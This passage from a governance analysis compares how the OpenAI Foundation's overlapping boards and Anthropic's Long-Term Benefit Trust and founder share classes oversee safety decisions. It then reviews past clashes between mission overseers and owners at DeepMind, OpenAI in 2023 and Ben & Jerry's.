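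In July the OpenAI Foundation added two bank executives to both boards, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY. In September it announced that Paul Christiano would join its own board and safety committee, but would only be an observer at the company. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He keeps his government post but will recuse himself there from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

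| After the change in | Foundation directors | On both boards | On the Foundation's board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 (no change) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

According to these announcements, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also voting members of the company's board. The number of shared directors grew in the year that OpenAI had promised to separate the boards further.

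Christiano's appointment came just before a deadline. Delaware required at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring, by late October 2026. Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. California instead calls for "at least one current NFP director" (a director of the nonprofit), in addition to Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role. Read literally, both phrases describe someone who was already a director in October 2025, and Christiano was not. Unless one of the earlier directors has also left the company's board, OpenAI has met California's condition only on a looser reading.

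California would have little reason to complain. The condition is meant to give the Foundation someone who can judge the company's decisions without having helped make them. A newcomer with Christiano's background is better placed to do that than a director who has just spent a year on the company's board.

### Can these directors oversee themselves?

Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) reports that AI watchdog groups are worried because most of the charity's directors also govern the company they are supposed to hold to its mission. If the company's board approved a dangerous release, the Foundation could replace that board. But nine of the eleven people voting on the replacement would have taken part in the original decision, or could have. They would have to conclude that they had been wrong and perhaps dismiss themselves.

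The two separate directors, Kolter and Christiano, could help the Foundation overrule the company's board only when that board was closely divided. This assumes that everyone attends, that simple majorities decide and that the shared directors vote the same way on both boards. If the company's board approved a release by five votes to four, the four dissenters and the two separate directors would have six of the Foundation's eleven votes, enough to reverse the decision. If the company's vote were six to three, they would have only five votes and would lose. Before Christiano joined, even a five-to-four decision would have produced a tie at the Foundation.

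Critics also question how independent the directors are of Altman. D'Angelo is the only remaining director who voted to dismiss him in 2023. The other nine joined either as part of the deal that brought him back or later, six of them after he regained his own board seat in March 2024. Altman sits on the board, which chooses new directors. How much he influenced each choice is not public, and a chief executive who wanted to avoid difficult questions would be unlikely to pick Christiano. Still, a director who owes the seat partly to Altman, and who knows that all but one of the directors who dismissed him have left the board, has reasons to avoid a confrontation with him.

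California also requires directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their duties to each, to remind them to put the mission before private interests. The company's chief compliance officer provides the training with outside lawyers, so the charity's directors learn how to oversee the company partly from one of its employees.

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned and to avoid "fragmented governance". A sensible argument supports this. A separate charity board might meet a few times a year, see only what the company's managers chose to show it, and learn about a risky release after the important decisions. Shared directors hear the test results and commercial plans first-hand. Two separate boards might also give managers contradictory orders during an emergency.

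The argument about information is weaker than it looks, because OpenAI already has another way to keep a Foundation director informed. Kolter has no vote on the company's board, but he may attend all its meetings and those of its committees. He must also receive everything that its directors regularly receive, as well as any further safety information they are given. OpenAI could give most of the Foundation's directors the same access, and they would be just as well informed without having to judge their own decisions. The risk of contradictory orders is real, but a second board adds no oversight if it can never disagree with the first.

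The structure is a better check on management than on the company's board. According to OpenAI, Altman is the only director on both boards who is not independent. The others can overrule him or dismiss him as chief executive, and he has no shares with which to vote them out. Zuckerberg's and Musk's directors lack that security. Altman also has no stake in OpenAI that would rise in value with a successful launch. However, Inside Philanthropy reports that his fortune lies in some 400 other companies, and at least one of these, the online forum Reddit, licenses its data to OpenAI.

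Not For Private Gain gave the final terms some credit for the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors and its power to halt a release. It argued that how OpenAI uses the structure may matter more than its legal details. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) quoted critics who considered the agreement full of holes. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* claims that the structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today", though that is a low standard if the comparison is with Meta or SpaceX.

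### A charity whose wealth is the company

Even if the boards were more separate, the Foundation would still have a financial interest in OpenAI. It started 2025 with about $14 million and ended the year with assets of about $167 billion, the latter figure according to a New York Times report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Nearly all of this was $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares.

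The Foundation's directors can therefore do a lot of good by making OpenAI more valuable. If a long pause in releases reduced the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion on its equity alone, more than 300 times the roughly $41 million it gave away in 2025. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years. OpenAI says these holdings tie the Foundation's resources to the company's growth. They also give the Foundation a reason against expensive precautions, and that reason is easy to defend because the money would pay for medical research and protection against the harms of AI.

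The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission, so they should not trade safety for a larger endowment. But the explicit ban on considering money in safety matters is in the company's charter. The memorandum requires the Foundation's directors only to advance the mission with loyalty and care, and a director could believe that a richer Foundation advances it.

### The planned stock-market listing

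OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a public share sale (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It had not decided on the timing. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the arrival of Vélez and Vince in July to a possible listing in 2027. Both men have run large listed companies, and their arrival is so far the clearest change on the boards that a listing might explain.

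In September Altman told *Fortune* that 2026 was a bad time to go public and that the company was prioritising safety, according to Dnews' *OpenAI*. By early December OpenAI had not gone public or announced any change to the Foundation's right to appoint directors.

The Foundation could keep control of OpenAI after a listing, because OpenAI could sell ordinary shares to the public while the Foundation kept its Class N shares and the right to fill every board seat. The Foundation could also sell much of its equity to pay for grants without losing that right. OpenAI would probably count as a controlled company under stock-exchange rules, but its agreement with California would still require a majority of independent directors.

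Before they buy shares, investors might press the Foundation to give up some of its vetoes or let other shareholders elect a few directors. SoftBank did something similar when it made half of its investment depend on lifting the profit caps. The Foundation could refuse, but nine of the directors deciding on the charity's behalf are also directors of the company, which might need to accept the terms to raise money.

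Once the shares trade, everyone will also be able to see what a delayed model costs. When *Vanity Fair* asked Altman about a fall in the share price, he replied "then it falls", according to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*. He can say this more easily than most chief executives because he owns no shares, though Brockman, the staff and the Foundation all do.

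## Anthropic: a trust that elects most directors, and a share held by the founders

At Anthropic, two bodies share the power that OpenAI gives to one charity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. The company's seven founders share a special vote that decides most other questions put to shareholders. Officers, rather than either of these bodies, approve models under the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the directors can overrule the officers. The outcome of a serious dispute over safety would therefore depend on who chooses the directors and who can change the rules for choosing them.

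### A shareholder created to stand in for the public

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely. Their case for the trust, which Anthropic published in 2023, begins with externalities, meaning a deal's effects on people who took no part in it. A customer who dislikes Anthropic's terms can ask for better ones or go elsewhere, but if that customer uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients had no chance to negotiate. They also cannot vote for the directors or sue them, even at a public benefit corporation (PBC).

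Anthropic created a new kind of shareholder, a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. The trust's purpose is the same as the one in Anthropic's charter. It holds a special share, Class T, which lets it vote on directors but gives it no claim on profits.

The trustees' job is to make sure that Anthropic strikes the balance expected of any PBC, and they do not have to put safety first. OpenAI's charter is stricter on this point, since it requires directors to ignore shareholders' returns when they decide safety and security issues.

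Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of ordinary business, where the company thinks profit and public benefit usually go together. It wanted the trust for rare decisions with very high stakes. One example it gave was ensuring that the company's leaders have reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, rather than making it their top priority to be first to market.

The trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in Anthropic's investment documents from 2021, the company's first year. The committee would not elect a director until 2023, and in the meantime the company and its outside lawyers developed it into the trust by looking for ways the design could fail.

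### Who the trustees are and what they hear

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and the trustees elect all later trustees. Terms last one year, so a trustee who wants to stay needs the support of the other trustees, but not of the founders or investors.

Anthropic's trustees are not allowed to have a financial stake in the company. The directors of the OpenAI Foundation can give away more money if OpenAI becomes more valuable, but Anthropic's trustees have no endowment that grows with the share price. This is probably the trust's clearest advantage over a nonprofit parent.

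The trust's first members were Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Zach Robinson and Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. By July 2026, only Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust, remained. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January; and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anthropic still planned to fill the fifth seat, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

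Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The membership supports this view, since none of the four trustees in July had a technical background comparable to Christiano's. They may not need one to judge whether a director is honest and careful, which is most of what the trust does. But a central banker and a judge will find it hard to tell whether a safety test was good enough, and someone else will have to warn them if it was not.

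The trust's formal right to information is narrow. Its Class T stock entitles it to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter Anthropic or its business. That presumably includes a merger, but might not include a worrying test result a week before a routine release. To learn of such results, the trustees depend on management and the directors they have elected, who may think them too minor to pass on. Zico Kolter is entitled to hear far more at OpenAI, where he may attend every board meeting.

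### From one director to a majority

The trust gained its power over the board in stages, tied to dates and to how much money Anthropic had raised. In November 2023 it elected one of five directors, and the plan was for it to elect three. Anthropic said it started slowly to allow time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, while a mature one affects more outsiders and needs more checks.

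The trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined. He now sits on the board's safety and risk committee.

The trust now has the right to fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the board had seven seats in September, one of them vacant. On a board of that size, the trust needs at least four seats for a majority. If it held exactly four and left one unfilled, the sitting directors would be three chosen by the trust and three others. Slow recruitment could therefore leave the trust without a working majority for a decision, even though its rights were intact.

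One of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board also has a more complicated rule than the rest, as Mowshowitz notes. If the trust needed anyone else's agreement to fill that seat, it could choose only three directors on its own, one short of a majority.

The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but it can replace most of the board, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. In 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust would have no power to dismiss any employee, even after it had filled three of the five board seats (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that the 2026 prospectus does not give the trust that power either.

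After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, worried investors and clients asked Brian Israel, then general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could. The trust had elected only one of five directors when Israel spoke, but its appointees can now outvote the rest of the board, so Hadfield's answer is the better one.

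The trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a controlled company under the rules of Nasdaq, where its shares trade, so Anthropic does not need an independent committee for nominations and governance. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the company is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. She is a founder, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. Committees of this kind usually recommend candidates for the board, so the exemption lets a founder join discussions about candidates, though the trust, which is independent of the founders, still has the final word on its own seats.

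### Five kinds of share

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a new structure modelled on founder control at the data company Palantir. The October prospectus described five classes of common stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
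| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Class N shares keep Anthropic's largest partners from gaining votes through their investments. Google can own a large stake in Anthropic and sell it computing power, but has no say in who sits on the board. The restriction depends mainly on who holds the share, so if Google sells one to an unrelated buyer, it generally becomes Class A and the buyer can vote it.

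Class F is a single share. Unlike Zuckerberg's supervoting shares, it has no fixed number of votes, so new stock cannot dilute it. If Class A holders have A votes between them, Class F gets:

(50.1 / 49.9) × A

When Class A shares cast 10 billion votes, the founders' share casts about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 5 billion Class A shares, the founders' share casts about 15.06 billion. The founders can therefore sell stock and dilute themselves for years without losing their majority on general matters, including the election of every director the trust does not choose.

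### How seven people cast one vote

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

Each member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, and a majority normally decides. Any four founders can therefore cast 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes, even if the other three and every outside investor disagree. Unlike Zuckerberg, who needs no one else's agreement, Dario Amodei needs three other founders to agree with him. Some decisions need more than a simple majority of the founders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

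The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, and each is free to vote them differently from Class F. They hold about 1.7 billion between them, by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which include some options and stock awards. That is roughly a tenth of the company. If f is the founders' fraction of all Class A votes, the seven together control:

50.1% + (49.9% × f)

If f is 10%, the founders have about 55% of the votes in total. The real figure should be somewhat higher, because Class N shares are part of the company's equity but carry no votes. If each founder's own shares carried 1.6% of all the votes, the total would be 50.1% plus 11.2%, or about 61%. The difference matters for any change that needs a larger majority, but hardly matters for an ordinary vote, which the founders win with Class F alone.

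The founders can deadlock if one of them abstains or leaves the group for good and the other six split three to three. Without a majority, Class F shares are generally voted in the same proportions as Class A shares, provided that enough Class A shares take part. If Class A holders vote 60% to 40% for a candidate, for example, Class F also splits 60 to 40, and the candidate wins. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the ordinary shareholders, much as a disagreement between Page and Brin could at Alphabet.

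Sharing the vote among seven people reduces the risk that one founder's greed or bad judgement decides the outcome, but how much depends on whether they would ever vote against each other. The seven have worked together for years, two are siblings, and they left OpenAI as a group. The Straits Times describes them as a bloc that has stayed united since the company began. In the prospectus, Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Their closeness may well have kept the mission intact through years of fundraising, but it also means that if Dario Amodei is wrong about a model, the other six may be wrong for the same reasons.

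### If the trust and the founders disagree

Suppose Anthropic's management wants to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees cannot forbid the release, but they can urge the Class T directors to stop it. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them. The new majority can then halt the release and, if management resists, appoint a new chief executive.

The founders' 50.1% does little to help management at this stage, because Class F does not vote on the trust's seats. The founders could pass a shareholder resolution in favour of the release, but it would normally be only advisory, because the directors manage the business in a Delaware company.

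The founders' main leverage is the possibility of changing the trust's powers. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from Class E, which carries votes only on special matters. In September, The Information described these votes as tie-breakers. The number of Class E votes an employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

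Giving this vote to people who have promised their shares away makes some sense. They will not get rich from those shares, so they have less reason to want a reckless release. But pledged shares fund more charitable work when the price rises, and the OpenAI Foundation faces the same temptation with its endowment. Employees also work for the founders and mostly chose to join them. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, which is a reason not to count on Anthropic's staff to be neutral.

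The outcome of such a dispute could depend on the order of events. In Delaware, shareholders can ordinarily vote on an amendment to a company's charter only after the board has proposed it. If the founders needed an ordinary amendment, they would need the support of directors whom the trust can replace, so the trustees could block it if they acted quickly. If the override works without the board, the founders need only persuade enough employees, and the trust's new directors might lose their seats soon after taking office.

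Anthropic's staff also have influence that does not depend on Class E. If many of its safety researchers sided with the trust and threatened to leave, the founders might give way without a vote. The trust is strongest when the founders are divided or the staff support it, and weakest when all seven founders agree and have the staff's confidence.

### Is the trust powerless?

Doubts about the trust predate the founders' share. In a 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks how AI companies handle safety, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust. Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could act against shareholders' wishes.

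He was objecting to an override clause that Anthropic had described in its announcement of the trust. The company expected the trustees to agree to most changes to the trust, together with either the board or the other shareholders. But it also included what it called "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The announcement did not give the size of that supermajority. Stein-Perlman later obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he considers the voting thresholds the only new information of even moderate importance.

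Anthropic defends letting a supermajority change the trust on the grounds that people rarely get a new institution right the first time. If the trustees turned out to be incompetent, or the trust's wording had unintended effects, a trust that nobody could change might ruin the company and its mission. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would know more about how the trust worked and the stakes would be higher. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend it to others.

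That defence justifies some kind of override, but not necessarily one held by shareholders, whose interests the trust is meant to balance against the public's. A court, or a panel with no shares, could also correct a badly written trust, and would have less reason to want a weak one. Anthropic might reply, perhaps correctly, that investors would not have provided billions of dollars on those terms.

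The Financial Times put the vote needed to remove the trust at 85%. Class F changes how much protection such a high threshold would give the trust.

If Class F counted towards the 85%, the founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points from Class A's 49.9, or about 70% of the Class A votes, including their own. Outside investors could never reach 85% without the founders' support, so Class F would fully protect the trust from them for as long as the founders wanted to keep it.

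If only Class A votes counted, the founders would have less power both to remove the trust and to keep it in place. With a tenth of those votes, they would need the support of about 83% of the other holders to remove it, and they could not save it on their own if nearly all the other holders wanted it gone.

Mowshowitz's reading suggests that the founders have an easier route, because it needs only the employees' support. If he is right, an 85% rule would be little evidence of how safe the trust is from the founders, even if the rule survived the listing. The founders have gained power since 2024, while the investors who worried Stein-Perlman then have lost some.

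Calling the trust "powerless" still seems too strong. Founders who wanted to overrule it would have to organise a vote and explain to employees, customers and the press why they were disabling their own safeguard. Meanwhile, the trust could change the board, and the new directors could hold up a release. A delay of a few weeks may be enough to fix a model or expose a problem. The founders might also decide that the fight would do them more harm than the delay.

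But a trust that expects to lose a dispute may never start one. Trustees who believe that the founders can abolish the trust have a reason to save their power for a worse emergency, and they may keep doing so indefinitely. Outsiders could not distinguish this from a trust that is satisfied with how the company handles safety. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, both Harvard scholars, doubt that mission guardians work.

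### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' Class F share could last a long time, but it is not permanent. It starts to lapse if Founder LLC has fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, the company takes back the share without paying for it, according to Libnanews. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the share.

The body that Anthropic presents as a group of seven could shrink to three founders, and any two of them, as a majority, would then control 50.1% of the general vote.

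Eligibility for the founders' special vote may depend on wealth as well as willingness to serve. Under the September plan, three founders had to keep a minimum number of shares. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If the minimum is high, they could lose the vote by keeping that pledge, which would give them a reason to delay donating.

When Class F ends, Class E ends with it, which removes the alliance of founders and employees that could overrule the trust. The trust keeps its right to elect most of the board, and Class A holders elect the rest. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from that point, but he expects this to happen well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If both predictions are right, the trust will have the most power only after the most dangerous decisions have been made.

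Once Class F is gone, Anthropic's directors will move to staggered three-year terms, according to KSL. Most large American companies have given up staggered terms because they make directors slower to respond to shareholders. But they also make a hostile takeover harder, and Anthropic has long worried about the wrong people gaining control of its technology. On a board of seven where the trust fills four seats, someone who bought every Class A share would control only three, and might need several annual meetings to fill them.

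Staggered terms would matter more if the trust also lost its share. Anthropic has planned for that possibility, which it says preserves "long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone outside the trust ended up with the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. This protects the mission's wording more than its substance, because the new holder could choose directors who sincerely believed that the company's existing commercial plans were best for the public.

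### The listing

Investors bought the shares knowing about these arrangements. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests and lower the value of Class A stock. It told buyers that they could not change the outcome of a general shareholder vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, above its target range of $70 to $78, and the founders sold another 23 million. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107 billion, including private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. This made it the largest share sale in history, ahead of SpaceX's in June. The shares opened at $111.50 and ended the day at $97.17.

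The demand shows that a safety trust and weak voting rights do not necessarily deter investors. It does not show that investors would tolerate an expensive safety decision, since they may have thought one was unlikely. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so buyers had some reason to think so.

At the offer price, the founders' combined stake was worth nearly $150 billion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The first-day rise added about $24 billion to the value of the shares in the prospectus. A founder who gives away 80% of their share still keeps a fortune. No outside shareholder can force the founders to release a model, but the founders' own wealth rises and falls with the company's sales.

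Contracts put further pressure on them. According to Wall Street Journal reporting that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and cannot cancel most of those deals. That averages at least $45 billion a year, against revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share sale, so it could afford to hold back a model for some months. A pause of several years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic would still owe most of the payments even if it had nothing new to sell.

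## What happened when overseers clashed with founders and owners

Anthropic's trustees have never fought the company's founders or investors in public, so nobody knows how such a fight would end. At three other companies, people who wanted to put a mission ahead of profit challenged those who ran or funded the business, and lost each time. DeepMind's founders asked Google for independence, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, and the directors of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, tried to end sales in territory that Israel has controlled since 1967.

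### DeepMind's bid for independence from Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. As part of the sale, Google promised an ethics board to review how the company used DeepMind's technology. DeepMind later declined to say who sat on the board, and outsiders could not tell whether it had the power to stop anything.

After DeepMind's sale to Google, its founders had no formal power over the parent company. They believed that no single company should control AI as powerful as the systems they were researching, and they tried for years to negotiate more autonomy. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), one of their ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called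 DeepMind?* (2021) describes another idea, which was to separate DeepMind partly from Google.

Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021, seven years after the sale. Hassabis told his staff on a video call that the effort was over and that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

Google owned DeepMind and paid for its staff and computers. If the founders resigned, they would have to leave the laboratory behind. They had been in a much better position to demand binding terms in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell.

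Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, in April 2023 to avoid falling behind competitors. Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he moved from chief executive to chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

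Google has also agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a commentary, claims that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. It also says that Alex Turner, who has since resigned, tried and failed to prevent the agreement. If that condition existed, nobody who wanted to enforce it had the power to.

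### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

OpenAI's directors had far more formal power than DeepMind's founders. In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman; Greg Brockman, its chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation. The directors chose their own successors and fully controlled the company's for-profit arm. Microsoft owned 49% of that arm but had no seat on the board, according to *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026). OpenAI had advised investors in writing to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

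The board needed four votes to dismiss Altman. He and Brockman were unlikely to vote for it, so the other four directors all had to agree.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and gave no examples. More detail came out in spring 2026, when a federal court in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk lost, but the trial produced sworn testimony from most of the people involved in the dismissal.

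Toner testified that the events leading to Altman's removal began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about him. The directors acted because of a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, rather than a single act, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. Toner learned from screenshots on Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and was not surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed. On a podcast in 2024, she had said that Altman did not tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and that he gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

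Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). McCauley, who also testified by video, joined the board in 2018 feeling "cautiously optimistic" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026) and resigned when Altman returned.

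Altman called himself honest and trustworthy. He said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

Some of the witnesses against Altman had interests of their own. Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI, as does Musk. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used their testimony to attack Altman's credibility. But Sutskever also had a strong reason not to damage OpenAI, since he estimated his stake in it at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. People in different positions described similar behaviour, and the complaint about ChatGPT concerns a simple matter of fact. The testimony makes it likely that the board was badly informed, but it is weaker evidence that Altman meant to mislead anyone.

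### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors told Altman in a noon video call, without Brockman, that they were removing him as chief executive and director. They made Murati interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. It said that day it remained committed to OpenAI and Murati, while privately pressing for Altman's return. Brockman resigned in protest, although by one account the board had already demoted him.

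Over the weekend Altman and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the board, and investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital campaigned for him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. That was a defensible reading of a charity's duties, since OpenAI existed to benefit humanity and not to stay in business, but it was a disastrous answer to give people whose jobs and savings were at stake.

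On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. In a memo to staff, the four directors called Altman's removal the "only path" to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues from OpenAI would join the company to lead a new AI research team.

By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. While Altman was out of his job, he asked Murati by text whether things were moving in a good or bad direction. She replied "Sam this is very bad", according to messages shown to the jury in 2026 (Fortune (2026)).

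Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo could still have outvoted Sutskever after he changed his mind, because only four directors remained once Altman and Brockman were gone. They had the same legal right to keep Altman out on Monday as on Friday, but almost no staff were still willing to work for them.

The board gave in on Wednesday 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. Every director except D'Angelo agreed to leave, and two new directors joined him. Microsoft later gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat the following March.

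### The WilmerHale review

The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not the full report. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the previous board had broken down. It concluded that the previous board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct did not make his removal necessary.

WilmerHale also criticised how the directors had removed Altman. They had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important partners, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. They had not expected their decision to destabilise the company.

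According to the summary, the directors' decision was not driven by concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. This seems to conflict with press reports that they thought Altman was moving too fast, and with his dispute with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. But a board can dismiss a chief executive for a lack of candour partly out of concern for safety. Directors who learn about releases from social media cannot judge whether those releases are safe, and cannot know what else they have missed.

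Two directors who joined the board as part of the deal that restored Altman oversaw WilmerHale's review, and they had little to gain from a finding that he should not have been reinstated. Without the full report, outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

Several of the people at OpenAI most concerned about safety left over the following year, including Sutskever, Murati and Jan Leike, a leader of its safety work. TIME reported that Leike said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he moved to Anthropic. Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

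### Ben & Jerry's and the sales in Israel

The third case is Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company whose overseers had unusually detailed legal rights. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started the company in Vermont in 1978 and built it around progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an independent board that would protect the company's social mission.

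Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. The nine independent directors chose their own successors, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, to whom every employee ultimately reported.

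The arrangement held for two decades. The board said that in 2008 the Unilever-appointed chief executive wanted to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever dropped the plan after the board objected. The directors sometimes considered suing, but the disputes stayed private.

Open conflict between the board of Ben & Jerry's and the company's owner, Unilever, began over the licence of Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman who had made and sold the ice cream since the late 1980s. Campaigners had pressed the board since about 2014 to stop sales in the territories beyond Israel's pre-1967 borders. Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location, so Zinger could not sell in Tel Aviv and refuse to sell in the settlements. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided over Unilever's objections not to renew his licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

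Unilever's control over staff immediately affected the announcement. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a sentence saying that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors, who were responsible for the brand's image but did not control its website, could only complain to NBC that the statement did not reflect their position.

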